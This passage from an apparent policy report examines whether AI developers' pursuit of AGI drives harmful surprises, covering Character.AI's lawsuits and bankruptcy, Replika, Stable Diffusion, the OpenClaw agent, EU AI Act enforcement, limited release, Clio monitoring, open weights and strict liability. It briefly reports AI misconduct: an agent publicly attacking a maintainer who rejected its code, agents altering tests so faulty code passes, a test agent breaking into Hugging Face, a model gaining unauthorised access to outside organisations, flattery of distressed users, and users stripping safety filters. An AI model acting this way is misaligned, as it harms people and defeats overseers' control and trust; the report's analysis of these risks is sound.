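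The first lawsuits ended without a trial. A judge had refused to dismiss Garcia's case on free speech grounds, but in January 2026 Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle it. They also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC 17 News. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that the companies did not disclose the terms and admitted no liability in the court filings. So no court decided whether the chatbots had caused any of the deaths or whether the company should have foreseen them. Character.AI and the families' lawyers later said they would work together on young people's safety.

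Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*). The company had more than $50 million in debt and also blamed high development costs (Law360, *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*). Giving up its own models had not made it profitable. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) notes that every conversation adds to a companion app's computing costs, so a lonely user who talks for hours is an expensive customer unless they pay or see a lot of advertising.

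The sale has raised doubts about whether the protections for minors will last. State attorneys general warned that the protections were voluntary and incomplete, and that a new owner could reverse them. They also objected to the sale of private chats. According to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026), the site had more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. On December 2 the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the buyer, Smirks and Pangs, had bid more than $32 million for the platform and would not receive the accounts of users under 18. The bankruptcy court still had to approve the sale and had scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8.

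### Products from developers without the goal

Replika, a companion app that the start-up Luka launched in 2017, is the closest comparison with Character.AI. Luka's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, had earlier trained a chatbot on the messages of a friend who had died. She was selling companionship, not trying to build AGI, but some users became so attached to the app that they grieved when an update changed it. Luka had removed erotic role-play in early 2023, when Italy's data protection authority was objecting to the app's risks for children. TIME reported that a moderator of a Replika forum wrote that members felt "anger, grief, anxiety, despair, depression, sadness". Luka soon restored the feature for existing users.

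Luka could have foreseen that users would become attached to Replika, because it sold the product as a friend and offered romantic relationships to paying customers. The scale of their grief may have surprised the company more. The case shows that AI companions can attract a large audience and cause harm without the goal of AGI, although Replika did for a time use GPT-3 from OpenAI, which was pursuing AGI.

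Stable Diffusion turns a written description into a picture. The start-up Stability AI released it in August 2022 with researchers from a German university and the software company Runway. It is narrower than a chatbot because it can't give legal advice or write a program, but it can draw almost anything, so no one can list all the pictures people will request. Users quickly made sexual images of real people with it. Like Grok's misuse, this was easy to predict after DeepNude.

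Stable Diffusion's developers had less control than xAI because they let people download the model. They included a safety filter, but users could remove it by changing a little code. For the next version, Stability AI took most sexual images out of the training data, though it could not retrieve the copies of the first version that people already had. The decision to publish the weights therefore explains much of the risk, and it had more to do with a belief in open software than with AGI. Yet the first version did use work from a company that wanted AGI, because it interpreted users' descriptions with CLIP, a model that OpenAI had published in 2021.

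The clearest recent example is OpenClaw, an AI agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025 under another name. It runs on the user's computer, takes instructions through apps such as WhatsApp, and can read email, browse the web and run programs. Steinberger began it as a personal project and gave away the code. People around the world adopted it within months. Criminals soon published hundreds of malicious add-ons for it, and the project began scanning add-ons for viruses.

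In February 2026 an agent running on OpenClaw submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing graphs. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain it, rejected the code. The agent then published an article attacking his character. A careful tester might have predicted malicious add-ons, which have been a problem in other software for decades, but would have been less likely to predict such an article.

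Steinberger did not need the goal of building AGI to release a very general and risky system. But OpenClaw has no language model of its own. Each user connects it to one, and many chose Anthropic's Claude or a model from OpenAI. The deployment required both the abilities that made the agent so general, which came mostly from very ambitious companies, and the decision by Steinberger, a hobbyist, and his users to give it access to people's computers. Steinberger joined OpenAI the same month.

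These cases differ in so many ways that it helps to set them side by side, with OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update for comparison.

| Product | Stated goal | Range of the system | Audience | Surprise | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI until August 2024 | AGI, beginning with AI friends | Open-ended chat with characters that users make | Millions, including many teenagers | Companionship and sexual role-play became common; a 14-year-old user died | Warning banner, filters for sexual content |
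| Character.AI afterwards | Entertainment | Much the same, increasingly on other companies' models | About 20 million a month, mostly aged 13 to 25 | Alleged encouragement of self-harm | Safety updates after a lawsuit; no open-ended chat for under-18s from November 2025 |
| Replika | Companionship | Open-ended chat, for a time using GPT-3 | Millions | Users grieved when romance ended | Restored erotic role-play for existing users |
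| Stable Diffusion | Freely available image generation | Pictures of almost anything | Anyone with a suitable computer | Sexual images of real people | Removed most sexual images from later training data |
| OpenClaw | A personal assistant | Most tasks a person can do on a computer, using other companies' models | Programmers at first, then a wider public | An agent attacked a volunteer in public; malicious add-ons | Began scanning add-ons |
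| ChatGPT, April 2025 | AGI | Most tasks a person can put in writing | 500 million a week | Flattery, including of people in distress | Withdrew the update within days |

Whatever goal their developers state, the products in the table all have a very wide range of possible uses, and harmful surprises occur under every goal. Releasing a broad system to the public therefore seems to be enough to cause such surprises. This favours the commercial and uptake explanations over any view that only companies seeking AGI cause them.

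But three of the four products made without an AGI goal, counting Character.AI after its founders left, got some of their breadth from developers with that goal or a similar one. DeepSeek, for example, says it is pursuing AGI. Stable Diffusion also used OpenAI's work, though to a lesser extent. The table can't show what these products would have been like in an industry where nobody wanted AGI. Replika existed before GPT-3 as a more limited chatbot, and people were already growing attached to it, so at least chatbot companionship didn't depend on GPT-3. OpenClaw is harder to imagine without the models that powered it.

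### Differences among companies that want AGI

If aiming at AGI largely determined how risky a company's systems are, companies with that goal should have similarly risky systems. Researchers could check this by giving the companies' AI agents the same tasks and counting how often each agent cheats, for example by changing a test so that its faulty program passes.

In a hypothetical example, two companies both want AGI, but one's agent cheats in 1% of runs and the other's in 60%. Their shared goal could not explain that gap.

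If two models from the same company also differed widely, the most likely reason would be differences in how the company trained and tested them. A customer choosing an agent would then learn more from the test results than from the company's mission statement.

Such a test would measure how agents behave on assigned tasks, but would not count unforeseen uses. Even an agent that never cheats could be used in a way its developer didn't foresee, such as running a school's disciplinary system. The test would also have to include companies without the goal of AGI to show whether they did any better. A wide gap among companies that want AGI would mean only that they differ in care or success. The goal could still raise the risk for all of them, just as smoking raises every smoker's risk of lung cancer even though those risks vary widely.

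### Why the comparisons settle so little

There are too few companies for a statistical test to be much use. If three of six companies aimed at AGI, and exactly three of the six had a serious scandal, all three scandals would fall on the AGI companies one time in 20 even if the goal made no difference. The real record is much less clear, because both groups have had scandals and there is no agreed way to say which group's were worse.

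Famous companies also receive more attention. Suppose a well-known company and an obscure one each have ten harmful incidents in a year, but journalists discover eight at the first and one at the second. The well-known company looks eight times as dangerous. Because OpenAI is the most famous AI company and the one that talks most plainly about AGI, newspaper reports and lawsuits will tend to exaggerate the effect of aiming at AGI. Character.AI was fairly famous too. A companion app with 50,000 users and no scrutiny from lawyers might have caused more harm per user without anyone noticing.

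A start-up's size and age can mislead in the same way. Shazeer thought Google was too worried about its brand to launch his chatbot, so some of the recklessness that seems to come from pursuing AGI may come from being a young company. Luka and Stability AI were also young. Separating the two effects would require comparing old, cautious companies that pursue AGI with old, cautious companies that don't. This is difficult because Google and Microsoft, which used to be easier to classify, have both moved towards AGI, or at least towards something that resembles it.

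A company's circumstances can also determine its goals. Character.AI stopped trying to build AGI when it could no longer afford to, so any change afterwards might come from having less money, fewer researchers or new managers. A successful company has the money to pursue a more ambitious goal. If people then use its products in more unexpected ways, its success could have caused both the new goal and the unexpected uses. Someone who classified Character.AI in September 2023 would have called it an AGI company, but by July 2025 they would have called it an entertainment company, even though teenagers could still open the same app and talk to the same characters.

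## Whether narrower purposes, limited release or monitoring reduce surprise

A developer can try to limit surprise by giving a system a narrower purpose, letting fewer people use it or monitoring more closely what they do with it. These attempts are a somewhat better test than comparisons between companies, because each changes mainly one thing.

If Gebru and Torres are right that systems with no defined task are the problem, a narrower purpose should prevent many surprises, and companies that want AGI will probably be reluctant to accept one. If the uptake explanation is right, a smaller or less varied audience should find fewer unexpected uses for the same model. The commercial explanation is mostly about timing. If it is right, companies will adopt a remedy when regulators, lawsuits or customers make it financially worthwhile, and drop it when it costs too much.

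### A law built around purposes

The European Union has gone furthest in regulating AI by purpose. The European Commission's *AI Act*, proposed in 2021, sorts AI systems by the risk of what people would use them for. High-risk uses include sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets credit. Companies that sell systems for these uses have to manage the risks and document what they have done, while the maker of a spam filter has hardly any duties.

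A chatbot had no obvious place in this scheme. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (2023) describes a system's purpose as one of the draft's foundations and warns that general-purpose systems might not fit it. In November 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, Slovenia, which was chairing the negotiations among member governments, suggested leaving such systems out. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) quotes the suggested text, under which they "should not be considered as having an intended purpose" and would not trigger the Act's requirements unless someone combined them with a high-risk application. A developer would therefore have had many duties if its program only sorted job applications, but none if the program could also do thousands of other things.

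Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) write in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that ChatGPT's popularity took EU legislators by surprise. General-purpose AI became one of the most disputed subjects in the negotiations, which ended in December 2023 after a 36-hour session. The final Act still sorts systems by purpose but has a separate chapter for general-purpose models.

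- The intended purpose is the use for which the provider intends a system, including the context and conditions, as set out in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documents.
- Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside that purpose that may result from human behaviour, or from contact with other systems, that someone could reasonably foresee.
- A general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks and can go into many other products. The definition leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

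Misuse in this sense depends on purpose, so if a company intends its assistant for anything legal, very little counts as misuse.

The duties on general-purpose models avoid this difficulty because they don't depend on what a model is for. Every provider must document its model for authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also deal with "systemic risks". The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) includes cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control and help with chemical and biological weapons among these risks. The Act presumes that a model carries such risks if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

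A company can still miss a danger that nobody has listed. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, by Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), offers a long catalogue of risks and ways to manage them, which safety engineers can use as a checklist. It warns that the catalogue is not exhaustive and that the key challenge is to overlook nothing.

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on models since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test models itself, order changes, and fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, as the lawyer Andreas Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

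The rules for high-risk uses were also due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed most of them to December 2027 and the rest to August 2028. One reason, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), is that the bodies writing the technical standards missed their deadlines. The largest attempt to make AI safer by tying it to a purpose has hardly started, so nobody can yet say whether it reduces surprise.

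The EU has moved faster against a use that was already well known. Since December 2, 2026, seven years after DeepNude, the AI Act has banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

The first disputes over enforcement concern two surprises that involved no customers. In one, an OpenAI agent under test broke into Hugging Face in July. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported that the Commission is investigating both companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient. Lawyers raised the more basic problem that the exemption for research may put testing beyond the Act's reach. A recital, one of the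 explanatory paragraphs reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, also exempts some purely internal uses of a model, but it adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

Uptake explains little about the Hugging Face break-in, because the agent was being tested and had no public users. Labeling the agent for a narrower purpose would not have helped either, because the failure was in containing a very capable agent.

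### Does forbidding a use prevent it?

A company that wants to avoid the high-risk rules can use its terms to ban customers from using its assistant for purposes such as hiring. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* reports that some providers have begun to do this. The commercial explanation predicts this response, since the companies changed their terms when a law made broad terms expensive.

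The same article considers a case in which Microsoft forbids customers to screen job applications with its assistant, Copilot, but one customer's employee does it anyway. Under the Act, anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The employer could become responsible for risk management and data checks without knowing what the employee had done. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, calls this a "massive time bomb".

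The law firm DLA Piper (2026) similarly argues that the user of a general-purpose system decides what it is for and may therefore take on the provider's duties. On this view, the terms of service mainly settle who is to blame.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system presented as broadly useful counts as intended for high-risk uses too, unless the provider consistently limits or excludes them. Banning a use in the terms is not enough if the advertising promotes it. The guidelines were still a draft in May 2026 and will not bind the courts, but they would at least stop a company from marketing an assistant for every purpose while disclaiming the uses that could get it into trouble.

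Even a consistent ban changes only the developer's stated policy, not what the system can do. In an invented example, 50 firms use an assistant to screen job applications, and 45 still do so after the developer bans it. The ban has prevented a tenth of the use and shifted the blame for the rest to the firms. To narrow the system itself, the developer would have to make it refuse such requests. A manager could get round the refusal by pasting in ten application letters and asking which writer has the most experience, and a rule broad enough to block that would also stop a teacher from comparing ten essays.

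Banning a use still helps, because honest customers can learn from the ban that nobody has checked the system for that use, much as they would from a datasheet. If the company monitors how customers use the system, the ban also gives it grounds to close an account.

### Giving a model to fewer people

OpenAI tried limited release early, with GPT-2. When it announced the model in February 2019, it published only the smallest version, partly because it feared that people would use the largest to mass-produce misleading news. It released bigger versions in May and August and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Meanwhile, it gave several universities access to study the risks.

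*GPT-2: 1.5B Release* (2019) reports that researchers at Cornell found people rated the full model's writing 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, hardly more than the 6.72 they gave the next largest version. A group at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. The episode doesn't show whether that was because the model was fairly harmless, as Altman now thinks, or because the delay in releasing it had given people time to prepare.

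The delay also depended on nobody else building the same model. In August 2019 two computer science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of the full model, three months before OpenAI released it.

The university researchers were looking for propaganda and fake news. In December 2019, a month after the full release, a student named Nick Walton used GPT-2 to run a new version of AI Dungeon, a game in which players could type any action. It soon had a large audience. The researchers missed this use because they had no reason to look for a game.

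Anthropic was much stricter with Claude Mythos Preview, which it withheld from the public in April 2026. Willison (2026) describes it as a general-purpose model that Anthropic considered so good at finding security flaws that the software industry needed time to prepare. Anthropic gave it to partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers found them.

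By May 22 about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The slow part of the work had shifted from finding flaws to checking them, telling the people responsible and repairing the software. This is useful to learn before a public release, because an attacker with the same model would have the advantage until the repairs were done. In June the company offered access to about 150 more organisations, as it announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

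Anthropic wants to build something very like AGI, yet it held back its most capable model for security reasons. This fits poorly with simple versions of both the claim that aiming at AGI causes risky deployments and the claim that commercial pressure does, since a public launch would presumably have earned more, at least at first. However, the company did gain publicity and closer ties with some very large customers, so its commercial interests may not have conflicted much with its caution.

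The partners' work is weak evidence of what the public would do with such a model. Suppose the first 50 organisations each had 100 engineers using it, and that one member of the public in 1,000 would try a particular use but only one engineer in 100,000 would try it at work. The chance that any of the 5,000 engineers tried it is about 5%, while 5,000 members of the public would almost certainly include someone who did. Adding 150 similar organisations raises the engineers' chance only to about 18%. Limited release prevents surprises while it lasts, as the uptake explanation predicts, but it only delays many of them until the wider launch.

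OpenAI now requires a review before its own staff can use a model that was previously limited to research, and another step before release. It has also introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. It explained these measures in *Managing frontier AI risk* after that year's training pauses. Reviewing staff use makes sense when agents can do damage inside a company or escape from it. But OpenAI's employees are even less varied than the early adopters among the public, and some of its expert testers had already failed to identify flattery as the problem with GPT-4o.

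### Watching what people do

A developer that can't predict how people will use a model can try to find out quickly. Tamkin and colleagues designed Clio so that Anthropic's staff could see what people were doing with Claude without reading their conversations. It works in stages:

1. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out names and other identifying details.
2. A program converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups summaries whose numbers are close together.
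3. A model gives each group a title and a description, again without private details.
4. The tool drops groups that come from too few people, and a model checks the rest for anything that could identify someone.
5. The tool arranges the remaining groups into broader categories for the staff to browse.

The great advantage of this method over tests and forecasts is that nobody has to name a use in advance. If thousands of carers began asking for messages in the voice of a dead husband, an analyst could see a group with a title describing those requests, even if no one at Anthropic had thought of that use.

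Clio can also reveal misuse that is invisible in a single conversation. Anthropic found a network of accounts using similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. The pattern broke Anthropic's rules, although no individual conversation did. But Clio hides a dangerous use by only three people, so Anthropic needs other tools to detect it, such as software that flags individual messages.

All these tools work after the event, so people can do a lot with a model before they are banned. On October 8, 2026, OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence operations, as The Record reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, with local staff who apparently didn't know whom they were working for, and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of their claims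 spread far enough that officials denied them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. The Iranian operators' AI-written comments on social media drew little attention.

OpenAI had foreseen and worried about this kind of misuse since GPT-2, but nobody could have been expected to predict the research centre. Most of what made it work happened outside ChatGPT, where OpenAI could not see it. An investigator can learn little from a request to draft an official-looking memo without also knowing who is asking and where the memo ends up.

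The report of a successful ban also leaves out the campaigns that OpenAI missed. Investigators could estimate how many there are with a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose two teams search separately. The first finds 20 campaigns and the second finds 15, including six that the first also found. The second team has therefore found 30% of the first team's campaigns. If it found the same share of all campaigns, there are about 50, of which the two teams together have found 29. The estimate will be too low if both teams tend to miss the same careful campaigns.

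Monitoring is most useful when it changes what a developer tests next time, as when OpenAI added checks for sycophancy after withdrawing the GPT-4o update. The developer can then anticipate a use it had not foreseen, though it still has to decide what to do about it.

### Models that anyone can download

Limited release and monitoring both depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. If the developer publishes the weights, people can run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't see their conversations, close their accounts or replace a faulty version. A user with some skill can also train away the model's refusals.

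Legal recalls face the same difficulty. In September 2026 a European Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The EU's AI Act defines a recall as getting a system back or disabling its use, and no company can do either with model files that people have already downloaded to their own hard drives.

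On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to closed ones. Closed models can therefore reach attackers too, though less completely than open models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and the agency said that good security practice would prevent nearly all those it had seen.

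These attacks were therefore not very surprising, and had little to do with any one company's wish to build AGI. Anthropic had warned when it announced Mythos that such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people who weren't committed to using them safely. If so, holding back a model gives defenders roughly as much time as a downloadable model takes to catch up. The best downloadable models are now some months behind the leading closed ones.

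Publishing weights also has benefits. A hospital can run a downloaded model without sending patients' records to anyone, and outside researchers can examine it in ways that a chat window doesn't allow. They may find faults that its developer would have missed or kept quiet about.

### Making developers pay for whatever happens

If nobody can foresee how people will use a system, a government could hold the company strictly liable, without asking whether it should have foreseen those uses. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took all reasonable care. American courts already apply this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting.

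In an appendix to Keep the Future Human, Aguirre proposes extending strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault, to AI that is highly general, capable and autonomous. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could recover full damages from any one of the responsible companies. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence. Ordinary fault-based rules would still cover AI that is weak, narrow, passive, trained with little computing power or demonstrably safe. Where a developer had to make a case for this treatment, an agency or approved auditor would first have to accept it.

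Strict liability could lead companies to test much more. Suppose a release will cause $50 million of harm, and courts would find the company at fault for $10 million of it. More testing would cost $20 million and halve the harm. Under the usual rules, the testing would save the company only $5 million in damages, so it isn't worth the cost. Under strict liability it would save $25 million, so the company would pay for it even without knowing in advance which harms it will prevent.

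The main objection is that developers would pay for the choices of people they don't control, and so would withhold useful systems. If an agent brings its users $500 million of benefits and its maker $40 million of profit, a $50 million bill for harm makes the product unprofitable, even though it does ten times as much good as damage. The maker could raise its prices or buy insurance, but insurers struggle to price a risk that nobody can describe. Aguirre would probably accept some of these losses, since he wants companies to build passive and narrow tools instead, and his exemptions reward them for doing so.

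Because of those exemptions, the proposal would also not cover many of the harms that have reached the courts so far. A chatbot that only answers questions is passive in Aguirre's sense, so a case like the Raines' would still depend on what OpenAI could have foreseen. Europe's revised Product Liability Directive, which governments have to put into national law by December 9, 2026, makes software producers liable without fault. But the victim has to show that the product was defective, and courts judge that partly by its reasonably foreseeable use.

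If a government imposed strict liability for harm caused by general AI, the results would be a good test of the explanations for why companies hurry. If they hurry mainly to make money, having to pay more for harm should slow them down. But a company that expected the developer of the first AGI to win nearly the whole market might consider the damages small by comparison.

A company might also go bankrupt before paying damages. A company worth $50 billion has no more to lose from a disaster costing $1 trillion than from one costing $50 billion. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil suggests charging extra damages when an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face might qualify, but a court would first have to estimate how much worse it could have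 been.
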